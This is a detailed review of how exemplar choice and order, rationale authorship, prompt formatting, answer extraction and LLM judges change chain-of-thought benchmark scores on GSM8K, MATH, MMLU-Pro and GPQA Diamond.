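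Across ten shuffles of A's exemplars, the lowest accuracy on GSM8K with code-davinci-002 was 59.8%. Shum and colleagues compare this with the published 63.1% and conclude that order still matters. The difference is 3.3 points, or 2.0 if the baseline is their own rerun. Both differences overstate the typical effect because they use the lowest of ten scores.

They then reordered the exemplars that Automate-CoT had chosen. The original order scored 68.4%, and five random reorderings scored between 66.6% and 67.8%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, about as small as the effect Wei and colleagues found with LaMDA. The original order scored highest of the six, which would happen by chance one time in six, but it also scored highest on SVAMP and on last-letter concatenation.

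The order of exemplars may matter more in longer prompts. Chung, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many-Shot CoT-ICL*, tested prompts with up to 128 exemplars on mathematics and on questions about detective stories. Across five random orders, the standard deviation of accuracy grew as they added exemplars, for both reasoning and non-reasoning models. On simple classification tasks, the standard deviation stayed low.

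### Exemplars with more steps

A's exemplars are short, mostly two or three steps. Shum and colleagues compared them with eight exemplars of nine steps each and with a set chosen by Automate-CoT. They sorted the GSM8K questions by the number of steps in the correct solution:

| Steps | Questions | Hand-written (%) | Nine-step (%) | Automate-CoT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 326 | 82.5 | 69.6 | 83.4 |
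| 3 | 370 | 71.6 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| 4 | 298 | 53.4 | 55.7 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 174 | 47.7 | 56.3 | 63.2 |
| 6 | 88 | 29.5 | 44.3 | 42.0 |
| 7 or more | 63 | 20.6 | 34.9 | 25.4 |
| All | 1,319 | 61.8 | 59.4 | 68.2 |

The nine-step exemplars helped on long problems but hurt on short ones, and the overall score fell because more than half of GSM8K's questions take two or three steps. With Automate-CoT's exemplars, the model answered 84 more questions correctly than with the hand-written set, and 64 of those were problems with four or five steps. One Automate-CoT set printed in the paper averages 5.4 steps per exemplar. This fits the team's conjecture that exemplars work best on problems of about their own length.

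Fu and colleagues came to a more favourable conclusion about long exemplars. They compared two sets of eight GSM8K training problems, all with human-written solutions. One set contained the problems whose solutions have the most steps, nine on average, and the other was chosen at random. The long set scored 66.6% against 60.4% for the random set with code-davinci-002, and 55.4% against 49.7% with text-davinci-002.

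The two teams' scores for eight nine-step exemplars therefore differ by 7.2 points on the same benchmark with the same model. The template may be responsible. In one of Fu and colleagues' tests, adding "Let's think step by step" raised the score by 5.0 points, and changing "Q:" to "Question:" raised it by another 4.0. Shum and colleagues also picked their nine-step exemplars at random, so they may have picked a weak set. Each team tested only one set, so there is no way to tell which explanation is right.

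Fu and colleagues are also inconsistent about which problems benefit from complex prompts. In the text, they report the clearest gains on problems with fewer steps, but in the caption of the accompanying figure, they report that simple prompts do better on GSM8K problems of three steps or fewer. Shum and colleagues' table matches the caption.

Longer exemplars also make the whole prompt longer, which might help by itself. To test this, Fu and colleagues compared eight exemplars of nine steps with 24 exemplars of three steps, so that both prompts had 72 steps. Accuracy on 200 validation questions was 58.5% with the long exemplars and 51% with the short ones. It was also 51% with nine-step exemplars that had about half as many characters per step, so the amount of explanation in each step seems to matter as well as the number of steps. Long exemplars don't always help. On MultiArith, code-davinci-002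 scored 95.8% with the long exemplars and 97.3% with random ones, and Flan-T5 11B, a much smaller model, scored 21.0% on GSM8K with either.

### Changing the rationales and taking a vote

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Rationale-Augmented Ensembles in Language Models*, kept the exemplar questions the same and changed only the rationales. They removed one exemplar from a hand-written prompt, gave PaLM the remaining exemplars followed by the removed exemplar's question, and sampled 1,024 rationales. They discarded the rationales with wrong answers and replaced the human-written rationale with a random one from the rest.

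They repeated this for each exemplar on four language tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy changed substantially with the rationale, and the model's version often did better than the human one. This comes close to testing the effect of authorship, but each prompt had only one new rationale, none of the four tasks was mathematical, and nobody matched the rationales for length. Wang and colleagues also noticed that the model tended to copy the style of the seed exemplars, so its writing wasn't independent of the human's.

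Since nobody knows in advance which rationales will work best, the team proposed using many and taking a vote. For every test question, PaLM receives 40 prompts with different sampled rationales, and the most common final answer wins. A simpler method, self-consistency, samples 40 replies to one fixed prompt and takes the same kind of vote. On GSM8K, the results were:

| What varies | Replies | Accuracy (%) |
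|---|---|---|
| Nothing | one, greedy | 56.5 |
| Rationales in the prompt | 40, greedy | 58.9 |
| Order of exemplars | 40, greedy | 59.6 |
| Nothing in the prompt | 40, sampled | 74.4 |
| Rationales in the prompt | 40, sampled | 73.8 |
| Order of exemplars | 40, sampled | 75.4 |

Changing the rationales added only 2.4 points with greedy decoding, and when replies were sampled it added nothing beyond ordinary self-consistency. Almost all the gain came from sampling different replies and voting. But on one language task, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, replacing every rationale in the prompt raised the score to 70.8%, compared with 66.9% for self-consistency.

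A vote reduces the damage from a bad rationale, but it also merges 40 prompts into one score. An evaluator who wants to know how much scores vary between prompts has to score each prompt separately before taking the vote.

### GPT-4's rationales and those of medical experts

In the medical tests of early 2023, GPT-4 scored no higher when clinicians chose the exemplars, but those exemplars had no rationales. Later that year, *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared rationales that medical experts had written for a Google model with rationales that GPT-4 wrote itself. Each prompt had five fixed exemplars, and there was no voting. On MedQA's 1,273 four-option questions, GPT-4 scored 83.8% with the experts' rationales and 86.9% with its own.

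The gap is about 2.2 standard errors, just large enough to make chance an unlikely explanation. The rationales are quite different. In one question, a marathon runner has rib pain, and the reader must choose the muscle that would help correct the problem. The expert just points out that the pectoralis minor is the only option that starts from the third to fifth ribs. GPT-4 first names the main muscle involved, notes that it isn't an option, and then explains how the pectoralis minor can move the ribs.

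Nori and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's rationales may suit its strengths and weaknesses better, or that the experts' rationales may contain assumptions that don't hold for every question. They also observe that GPT-4's rationales are longer and more detailed, which might be enough to explain the result. They don't say whether the two prompts used the same five questions.

Nori and colleagues made the comparison while developing Medprompt, a method that scored 90.2% on MedQA. Medprompt finds the five training questions most similar to each test question and shows them with GPT-4's rationales. It does this five times with the answer options in different orders, then takes a vote. GPT-4 writes the rationales without seeing the correct answers, and the usual filter removes any that reach a wrong answer. The researchers acknowledge that faulty reasoning can still pass the filter.

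### Author, selection and length

Longer solutions can raise scores as much as Automate-CoT does, even when humans write all of them. Fu and colleagues gained about 6 points by replacing random human solutions with longer human ones. With LaMDA, Annotator A's concise rationales scored 3.2 points lower than A's full ones on the same questions. Wording may also affect scores. When Shum and colleagues edited eight selected exemplars by hand to make their style worse, keeping the questions, order and number of steps, scores fell by about 2 points.

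The effect of the search is harder to isolate. On gpt-3.5-turbo, Shum and colleagues compared Automate-CoT with a method that takes one exemplar from each cluster of similar questions without using validation scores. The hand-written set scored 63.1% on GSM8K, the clustering method 66.4% and Automate-CoT 68.0%. Averaged over eleven tasks, the figures were 73.6%, 73.8% and 76.4%. If both methods chose from the same pool, the search accounted for about a third of the gain on GSM8K and nearly all of the average gain.

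Testing the winner on new questions doesn't make such a comparison fair. Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each medical dataset until they had finished designing Medprompt, which scored 91.3% on those questions and 90.6% on the rest. This is good evidence that they hadn't fitted the prompt to particular questions, but it doesn't show how well the experts' rationales would have done if someone had spent as much effort choosing among them. Likewise, a fair test of Automate-CoT would require running the same search over the human solutions in GSM8K's training set.

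One comparison without a search found almost no difference between human-written and model-written solutions. Zhang and colleagues prompted text-davinci-002 with random GSM8K questions and the dataset's human solutions, and it scored 47.6%. It scored 47.9% with Auto-CoT's exemplars, some of which were wrong. The two prompts used different questions, which could have masked a small effect of authorship.

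More recent work gives mixed results. *Transforming Expert Knowledge into Scalable Ontology via Large Language Models* (2025) compares human and model rationales for Anthropic's Claude models on a task of organising expert concepts. The model rationales generally did better, but Claude 3 Haiku, the weakest model tested, was an exception when given three exemplars. Its accuracy was 53% with human rationales and 38% with model ones. With ten exemplars, the figures were 54% and 55%. An evaluator who had tried only the three-exemplar prompts would have concluded that human rationales work much better for this model.

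In *Not the Example, but the Process*, Gwak, Jung and colleagues (2026) had models invent both the problems and the solutions. When the team used these as ordinary exemplars, GPT-4.1's accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 48.8% to 49.1%. When the model invented and solved a problem in the same reply as the test question, it scored 57.9%. Writing exemplars may therefore help a model more than being given them. However, PaLM solved 57% of GSM8K problems in 2022, so GPT-4.1 should score far higher than 49%. Something in the template or the answer extraction probably lowered the scores, and it might have affected the three set-ups differently.

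Chung and colleagues argue that exemplars should be easy for the model being tested to understand, and they report that weaker models do best with rationales those models wrote themselves. If that's right, the effect of a "model-written" prompt depends on which model wrote it, because a stronger model's rationale could be harder for a weak model to use than one it wrote itself. The result for Claude 3 Haiku doesn't necessarily contradict this, since another model may have written the rationales in its prompt. Experiments that use exemplars from strong models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max change the author and the difficulty of the reasoning at the same time.

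## Formatting and the extraction of answers

A template can change a model's score by changing which answers the model gives, or by changing only how it words them, which affects how many correct answers the scoring program recognises.

Suppose a question asks how many pencils Maya has left after she buys 4 boxes of 12 and gives away 6. A model calculates 4 × 12 = 48 and 48 − 6 = 42, puts 42 in a box, and adds, "This assumes that all 4 boxes were full." An extraction rule that takes the last number in the reply gets 4 and marks the reply wrong. The same rule would have found 42 if the template had told the model to stop after the boxed answer. But if the template had led the model to skip the working and answer 44, no extraction rule could have recovered the correct answer.

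Both effects can occur together. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly under one template, but the rule misses 6 of those answers. The score is 74%. Under another template the model gets 77 right and the rule misses only 1, for a score of 76%. The second template looks better by 2 points even though the model solved three fewer problems. In general,

score = share correct − share correct but missed + share wrong but credited

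The last term covers lucky matches, such as a wrong reply that happens to end with the right number. An evaluator can see how much of a score depends on the last two terms by keeping the template fixed and changing only the scoring rule.

### Correct answers that the scorer missed

The Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, used 1,324 of the hardest MATH problems and a prompt with five exemplars. The exemplars ended with a closing line taken from the Minerva prompt, which every reply had to copy. In October 2024, ChuckMcSneed pointed out on the leaderboard's forum, in a post titled *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, that Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct scored far lower on MATH than related models. The maintainers replied that the model wasn't using the required ending, and that correct answers in any other form didn't count.

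Four months later, Hugging Face, which runs the leaderboard, replaced the scoring code and re-evaluated all 3,751 models. According to *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), the average model was credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled because DeepSeek models usually put their answers in a box, which the old code couldn't read. The top 20 models in mathematics changed drastically.

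The old program failed at three steps. It often couldn't find the answer, for example when a reply concluded that someone has a boxed 5 cars. When it found an answer, it sometimes couldn't convert it into a mathematical expression, as with matrices, intervals and "100%". Even when it converted the answer, it treated 0.333333 and 1/3 as different numbers.

The average gain is fairly small compared with the change for Qwen and DeepSeek, so the fault distorted comparisons between model families much more than it lowered scores in general. These models used their own endings even though every exemplar showed the required one. An evaluator could defend the strict rule as a test of whether a model copies the format it is shown, but the score then measures that as well as mathematics.

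A failure that looks like bad extraction can also come from the reply itself. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) describes a case in which the researchers reused a template that told models to put the answer in a box and gave a box containing the word ANSWER as an example. Some models copied that box exactly. The paper reports that taking the first box in a reply instead of the last changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, since these replies almost always had just one. The models also had only 50 tokens for each reply, which left little room for working that might have revealed another answer. Fixing the problem required changing the template, because the copied replies contained no answer for a better extraction rule to find.

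### Formats with the same meaning

*Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) measured how much accuracy depends on formatting alone. The exemplars and their order stayed fixed, and only details such as capital letters, colons and spaces varied.

They first wrote a small grammar of formats. Each field has a label such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text, and other characters join the fields. For lists of options, the grammar also sets the numbering (A, 1 or I) and the brackets around it. A program picks a random value for each part, under rules that exclude unnatural combinations. If the numbering changes from A and B to I and II, the instructions change to match.

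For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, the team drew ten formats and subtracted the lowest accuracy from the highest. The median range was 7.5 points, and the largest was 76, for LLaMA-2-13B. The team estimated that drawing 20 formats instead of ten would widen the range by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Measured by standard deviation, the prompt spread was smaller, with a median of about 4 points across 500 formats on each of 30 tasks.

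Adding exemplars didn't eliminate sensitivity to format. In a search over 320 formats with LLaMA-2-70B, scores on a quarter of the tasks had a range of at least 29.2 points with one exemplar and at least 31.0 points with five. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions were also sensitive. GPT-3.5 had a median range of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. All these models are now old, and the exemplars showed answers without rationales, so the numbers don't apply directly to chain-of-thought prompts with newer models.

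A format that suited one model did not reliably suit another. When one format beat another with a given model, it also did so with a second model only 56% to 61% of the time, where 50% would be chance. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B beat the other by at least 2 points under one format, there was a 14% chance that it would lose by at least 2 points under a different format.

Most of these results come from a scoring method that can't miss an answer. The program compares the probabilities that the model assigns to the valid options and counts the highest as its choice. Sclar and colleagues also tried letting the model write a reply and checking whether it began with the correct answer. The median range then rose to between 12 and 28 points, depending on the model. Many of the extra failures were replies that matched no valid option at all. Accuracy and the share of replies that matched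 some option had a correlation of 0.64 to 0.76 for the LLaMA-2 models, and more than 0.93 for the Falcon models. (These figures mix differences between tasks with differences between formats, so they don't measure the effect of format alone.)

The scoring method can change which format looks better. In one task, the model must identify which of four types of stereotype a passage contains. Replacing the colons after "passage" and "answer" with spaces raised accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6% when the scoring program compared probabilities, but lowered it from 61.2% to 33.2% when the program checked the written reply. This comparison assumes that both results come from the same model, which seems likely.

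Tiny prompt changes can still disrupt newer models. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character between exemplars and tested 30 different characters on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark with four options per question. The accuracies below are percentages.

| Model | Best | Worst | Mean | Prompt spread (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
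| Llama-3.1-8B | 52.0 | 33.7 | 39.8 | 3.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 60.2 | 30.8 | 43.4 | 6.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 65.0 | 41.5 | 49.7 | 5.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 80.2 | 64.2 | 73.7 | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 33.0 | 69.3 | 8.8 |

GPT-4o has the largest range, 45.6 points, but its lowest score comes from using a question mark as the separator. That one character accounts for more than half of the variance across all 30 separators. An evaluator who picked a separator at random would usually have got a score much closer to 70% than to 33%.

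These scores don't show how many of the lost points were correct answers in an unexpected form, but some of the loss is probably a real change in the answers. On a task that required looking up a key in a list, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy ranged from 0% to 95% depending on the separator between exemplars. Using a line break instead of a space also increased the model's attention to the correct key by 25%. When Su and colleagues added a line that told Llama-3.1-70B which separator to expect, its average accuracy on a set of commonsense questions rose from 52.2% to 77.8%.

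### Twenty-four prompt styles on MMLU-Pro

In *MMLU-Pro*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) tried 24 reasonable prompts and found that prompt style affected scores much less on their new benchmark than on the original MMLU. A model's scores on the new benchmark usually varied by about 2 points, and by at most 3.74. On the original MMLU, they usually varied by 4 to 5 points, and by at most 10.98.

The team attributes the steadier scores to the design of MMLU-Pro, which has harder questions, ten options instead of four, and fewer faulty items. The standard MMLU-Pro prompt also includes five exemplars with rationales for each subject, so models reason before they choose. That might also steady the scores, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

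MMLU-Pro's extraction rule looks for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. If that fails, it tries a second pattern, and if that also fails, it picks an option at random. With ten options, a random pick is right about a tenth of the time. If 5% of a model's replies were unreadable, the guesses would add about half a percentage point to its score, and readers could not tell from the score that extraction had failed. Counting unreadable replies separately would be more informative.

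Extraction errors hardly affected GPT-4o's score. Experts examined 120 of its wrong answers and attributed 1% to extraction and another 5% to the model not selecting any option. GPT-4o scored 72.6%, so perfect extraction would have added only about 0.3 points. The experts checked one strong model under one prompt, and a weaker model might lose more points to extraction errors.

### Scoring by a model instead of a rule

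In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) made the fullest attempt to separate the two effects. They suspected that rigid scoring had exaggerated the sensitivity found in earlier work. They tested four small open models (LLaMA-3.1-8B, Qwen2-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Ministral-8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), using 12 templates for each benchmark. For the multiple-choice tests, the templates differed in their instructions, how they labelled the options and how they asked for the answer.

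The team scored the models both with each benchmark's conventional method and with another model as a judge. For the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the conventional method was log-likelihood scoring, which compares the probabilities of the options, as Sclar and colleagues' program did. For NarrativeQA, a set of questions about stories, it was the word overlap between the reply and the reference answer. For MATH, it was a parser that simplifies expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. The judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

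The table shows the average rank correlation between model rankings under two templates. The first two numeric columns use the same models.

| Benchmark | Conventional scoring | Judge, same models | Judge, all seven models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | – |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
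| SimpleQA | – | – | 0.81 |

ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA contain school science questions, and SimpleQA contains questions with short factual answers. The conventional results for the multiple-choice tests cover only the four open models. The NarrativeQA results cover one open model and the three commercial ones because the stories were too long for the other models.

The judge also reduced the differences in accuracy between templates. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy under log-likelihood scoring ranged from 25%, the level of guessing, to 90%. The standard deviation across the 12 templates was 28 points, compared with 0.5 points under the judge. The paper gives the range under the judge as 0.17, or 17 points, which is impossible with such a small standard deviation. The correct figure is probably 1.7 points.

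Older models benefited in the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat's spread across prompts fell from 14.1 points to 1.8 with a judge, and its mean accuracy rose from 37.1% to 55.9%. So the improvement isn't just a result of newer models being less sensitive to different templates.

Hua and colleagues conclude that much of the reported prompt sensitivity is an artefact of evaluation. The evidence for this is strong for log-likelihood scoring, but the seven-model figures make the agreement between templates look better than it is. On ARC-Challenge, each commercial model had a higher average score than every open one. If the same were true of GPQA Diamond under every template, and the order within each group were random, the average rank correlation would still be 0.75, because the commercial models would always rank above the open ones. The rise from 0.15 to 0.90 on GPQA Diamond therefore reflects both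 the effect of the judge and the addition of three stronger models. With the same four models throughout, the correlation rises from 0.15 to 0.50, and a correlation of 0.50 still allows a lot of reordering.

The change of scoring method also changed what the models had to do. Under log-likelihood scoring, a model writes nothing, whereas a judge needs a written reply, which may include working. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) summarises research that found a model's most probable option letter often differs from the answer it writes. The improvement on the multiple-choice tests therefore can't all be due to better recognition of the same answers.

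NarrativeQA is a cleaner test because both methods, counting shared words and using a judge, score written replies. Counting shared words gives "Fifty years" only half credit when the reference answer is "50 years", but a judge can treat them as equal. Switching to the judge raised the rank correlation from 0.59 to 0.87, though the paper's text gives the first figure as 0.40.

Of the six benchmarks, MATH is the closest to the usual chain-of-thought tests, and there the judge made no difference. The parser already gave a rank correlation of 0.96. The MATH templates differed in their exemplars as well as their wording, so the ranking of the models was stable across more than changes in layout. The exemplars may still have affected accuracy, because the correlation only reflects changes in the order of the models.

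### Stable averages and changing answers

Hua and colleagues also had three students check whether replies were correct. For each benchmark, the students marked 600 replies from one model, covering 50 questions under all 12 templates. The students' majority verdict agreed closely with the judge's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.98 on GPQA Diamond and 0.86 on MATH.

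The students' marks also show how often a model was consistently right or consistently wrong on a question.

| Benchmark | Model | Same result under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% |

For about half of the GPQA Diamond questions, whether Gemma-2 answered correctly depended on the template. People graded these replies, so rigid extraction can't explain the changes. The team cites the same table as evidence that templates have minimal impact on correctness, which is hard to accept for GPQA Diamond and MATH.

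But agreement across all 12 templates is a demanding standard. If each template had an independent 5% chance of producing an unusual result on a given question, only 54% of questions would have the same result every time. The samples are also small. With 50 questions, the 52% has a standard error of about 7 points. Each figure also describes only one model.

Average scores can stay stable while individual answers change, because gains and losses cancel. Suppose that switching templates changes the result on a fifth of the questions, with gains and losses equally likely. On GPQA Diamond, about 40 of the 198 results would change, and the two scores would typically differ by about √40 questions, or 3.2 points. On MMLU-Pro's 12,000 questions, the typical difference would be only 0.4 points. Small open models often score within a few points of each other on hard questions, so differences of this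 size could account for much of the reordering of models that remained on GPQA Diamond under the judge.

Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) observed this cancelling in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*. They asked GPT-4o each GPQA Diamond question 100 times with a polite instruction ("Please answer the following question") and 100 times with a command ("I order you to answer the following question"). Accuracy on individual questions differed by up to 60 points, sometimes in favour of politeness and sometimes against it, but the differences balanced out over the whole benchmark. With 100 replies per wording, the standard error of the difference on one question is at most 7 points, so the largest differences are not due to chance, even though the researchers picked them out from all the questions.

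Removing the instruction on how to format the answer lowered the overall score. This could mean that the model's answers were worse, that the extraction missed more of them, or both. GPT-4o also gave inconsistent answers to identical prompts, even at a temperature of 0, which is supposed to remove most of the randomness. Some of the changes that Hua and colleagues found between templates might therefore have occurred even if the template had stayed the same.

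The cancelling is reassuring for someone who only wants an average score, especially on a large benchmark, but less so for anyone who wants to know whether a model can solve a particular problem, or who studies the questions that one model gets right and another gets wrong. A list of "solved" questions from a single template would include some that the model fails under another.

### The judge's own prompt

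A judge is also a language model that needs written instructions. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) responded to Hua and colleagues by giving 25 judges 880 items, each with two wordings of the same instruction. For example, a judge might receive "Is this statement factually correct?" and then "Is the following statement accurate?" about the same statement.

A judge can also disagree with itself when nothing changes, so the team issued each wording twice. They then subtracted the judge's agreement with itself on identical prompts from its agreement across the two wordings. Averaged over the judges with a high enough rate of agreement on identical prompts, rewording reduced agreement by these amounts:

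| Task | Loss of agreement (points) |
|---|---|
| Rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5 | 18.1 |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 |
| Choosing the response that people preferred | 4.5 |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 |

Bellibatlu and colleagues corrected for the similarity between judges, several of which came from the same developers. After the correction, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above 2 points, the smallest loss the team considered important. The five-point scale explains much of the coherence loss. When the team merged the scale's ratings into "high" and "low", the loss fell by 59%, to 7.4 points.

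*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found a larger effect in a smaller experiment. It compared two equivalent judge prompts on ten questions with two judges, and the preferred response changed in 5 of the 20 cases. However, choosing between two responses is harder than checking an answer against a key, and none of the four tasks in *JudgeSense* gives the judge a correct answer to compare with.

*Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Subasic, Levert and colleagues, 2026) uses a set-up closer to that of Hua and colleagues. In one of its tests, judges compare a reply with the correct answer and rate its accuracy and completeness from 1 to 5. Each of five judge models received five wordings of the instructions. Agreement between repeated runs with the same wording was 0.89 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two sets of ratings. Agreement across the five wordings averaged 0.47, but it differed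 greatly between judges, with 0.85 for GPT-oss-120B and 0.20 for a Qwen model.

Rewording the judge's instructions also changed the ranking of the models under test. Subasic and colleagues had a fixed judge rate four models on SQuAD v2, a set of questions with reference answers. The average Kendall rank correlation between wordings was 0.18, and GPT-4o ranked anywhere from first to third. On a test of conversational replies, however, the ranking stayed the same under every wording, even though judges were generally less consistent on open-ended ratings of that type. The gaps between the models probably matter here, since a few changed verdicts can reorder models that are nearly equal, and each ranking used only 100 examples.

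These results weaken the case for treating a judge as a neutral replacement for an extraction rule, but they don't overturn Hua and colleagues' main finding. Their judge only had to decide whether two answers matched, which is simpler than giving a rating out of five, and it agreed well with human judgments on GPQA Diamond and MATH. Replacing Gemini with GPT-4o-mini as the judge on ARC-Challenge only changed the rank correlation from 0.95 to 0.96. They didn't report testing reworded judge instructions, so it is unclear how much their results depend on the wording.

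For mathematics problems with a definite answer, a good parser removes the need for a judge. It gave the same rank correlation as the judge on MATH, and anyone can rerun it on the same replies and get the same score. A judge is more useful where correct answers can take many forms, as on NarrativeQA, but the students and the judge agreed less well there, with a kappa of 0.67.

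## What exemplars still do for strong models

A model could learn at least three things from Annotator A's exemplar about the trees. It could learn the answer format, since the text ends with "The answer is 6." It could learn the style and length of the reasoning, here three short sentences of plain arithmetic. It could also learn to solve the problem by subtracting the old number of trees from the new one.

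If exemplars only teach the format, they become unnecessary once the scoring program can extract the answer from every reply, or once the model reliably follows an instruction about how to end its reply. If they teach a way of solving problems, they should raise the score under any scoring rule.

### Rationales with invalid reasoning

One way to separate these effects is to make the reasoning in the exemplars invalid and change nothing else. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) did this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using lightly edited versions of A's exemplars. In one of them, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The valid rationale adds 32 and 42, then subtracts 35 to get 39. The invalid one starts with the sister having 10 more than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39 as well.

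The team wrote other versions with the steps in the wrong order, or with a rationale about a different problem altogether, such as how long Patricia wants her hair to be. It tested text-davinci-002 on 800 GSM8K questions:

| Rationales in the exemplars | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 15.4 |
| Valid | 48.5 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 |
| Steps in the wrong order | 23.1 |
| About a different problem | 11.0 |

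Valid reasoning did help, since invalid rationales lowered the score by 9 points, about five times the standard error of that difference. But invalid rationales still produced nearly three quarters of the gain that valid ones gave over a prompt with no rationales. When the model answered correctly, its reasoning was almost always sound, so it evidently didn't copy the faulty logic. It was more likely to copy irrelevance, as 15 of the 20 replies the team read drifted away from the question when the rationales were about other problems.

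*Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) reports a similar result on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks. Exemplars with invalid rationales scored nearly as well on average as exemplars with valid ones, and better than exemplars with only answers.

In the 2022 experiments, only Flan-PaLM scored about the same after every change to the exemplars. Google had trained it on worked solutions to both types of task in the study. This suggested that a model that has seen enough worked solutions in training may not need any in the prompt.

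### Eight exemplars against none

Developers now train most models on many worked solutions. Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, tested whether such models still benefit from exemplars in mathematics. They used the full GSM8K and MATH test sets and open models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3, Gemma 2 and Ministral families, with up to 72 billion parameters. In every prompt, with or without exemplars, they told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box.

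On GSM8K, the zero-shot prompt scored higher than every prompt with exemplars when the evaluation library read the boxed number as the answer. A's eight exemplars had seemed to help because the library originally took the last number in each reply, and models given no exemplars often kept writing after the boxed answer.

That first comparison favours the zero-shot prompt because the team corrected the scoring only for that prompt. In later comparisons, they applied the corrected rule to every prompt. They also tried seven ways of choosing eight exemplars from the training problems. Some methods select problems similar to the test question, some select a varied set, and one, from Fu and colleagues, selects solutions with many steps. The team also drew exemplars at random.

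For most models on both benchmarks, none of these methods clearly beat the zero-shot prompt, and many did worse. Changing the number of exemplars made little difference. On GSM8K, four or six exemplars with many steps beat the zero-shot prompt on two models, by only about 0.2 points, or roughly three questions. On MATH, nearly all the prompts with exemplars scored lower than the zero-shot prompt.

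Each score comes from a single run with greedy decoding, and the paper gives no error bars. Cheng and colleagues argue that error bars aren't needed because greedy decoding gives the same reply every time, but greedy decoding removes only the error caused by randomness in the replies.

Error counts in the paper's appendix allow a rough estimate of the uncertainty from the test questions. On GSM8K, Llama 3.1 8B got 91 questions wrong both with and without exemplars, 92 only without them, and 91 only with them. Its two scores therefore differ by one question, although the result changed on 183 of the 1,319 questions. The standard error of the difference is about √183 questions, or 1 percentage point. For this model, the data are compatible with exemplars raising or lowering accuracy by up to 2 points. The overall pattern is more convincing than any single comparison because the results agree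 across many models and selection methods.

### Masked, scrambled and better exemplars

If exemplars mainly teach the format, the closing phrase should be their most useful part. To test this, the team replaced parts of A's exemplars with "xxx". Accuracy on GSM8K fell when they masked the questions, and fell again when they also masked the rationales, leaving only "So the answer is" and the answer. With everything masked, accuracy returned to the zero-shot level.

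The closing phrase alone therefore helped somewhat. But these tests used the old extraction rule, so scores may have dropped after the rationales were masked either because the models solved fewer problems or because they wrote more replies that the program misread. Running the same masked prompts under the corrected rule would show which.

A's short rationales may be too simple for a strong model. The team replaced them with solutions by two stronger models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5-Max, and tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 72 billion parameters. DeepSeek-R1 is a reasoning model, and its solutions are long. In one exemplar, Kalinda places 4 puzzle pieces a minute, her mother places half as many, and the puzzle has 360 pieces. DeepSeek-R1's solution goes back over the sentence about the mother before adding the two rates. Because these exemplars are so long, the team used at most four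 in a prompt.

Both kinds of exemplar generally did better than A's eight. They usually didn't beat the zero-shot prompt, though they did in a few cases, such as Qwen2.5-72B on MATH with six exemplars written by Qwen2.5-Max. The models also didn't start checking their own work as DeepSeek-R1 does. So the quality of the rationales still affected the score, but mainly by changing how much accuracy the model lost compared with having no exemplars.

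The team then damaged the solutions in all three kinds of exemplars by replacing half the words with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word. In most cases accuracy hardly fell, and Qwen2.5-72B sometimes scored slightly higher with half the words replaced. Text-davinci-002, by contrast, had lost more than half its accuracy when only the order of the steps was wrong. The template probably helped the newer models, because the instruction about reasoning and the box stayed intact in every exemplar.

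Cheng and colleagues conclude that strong models tend to ignore exemplars. They also found that Qwen2.5-7B had low attention to the exemplars, where attention measures how strongly a model draws on each earlier part of the text as it generates more. This is weak evidence because it comes from one model, and a passage with low attention may still affect the answer.

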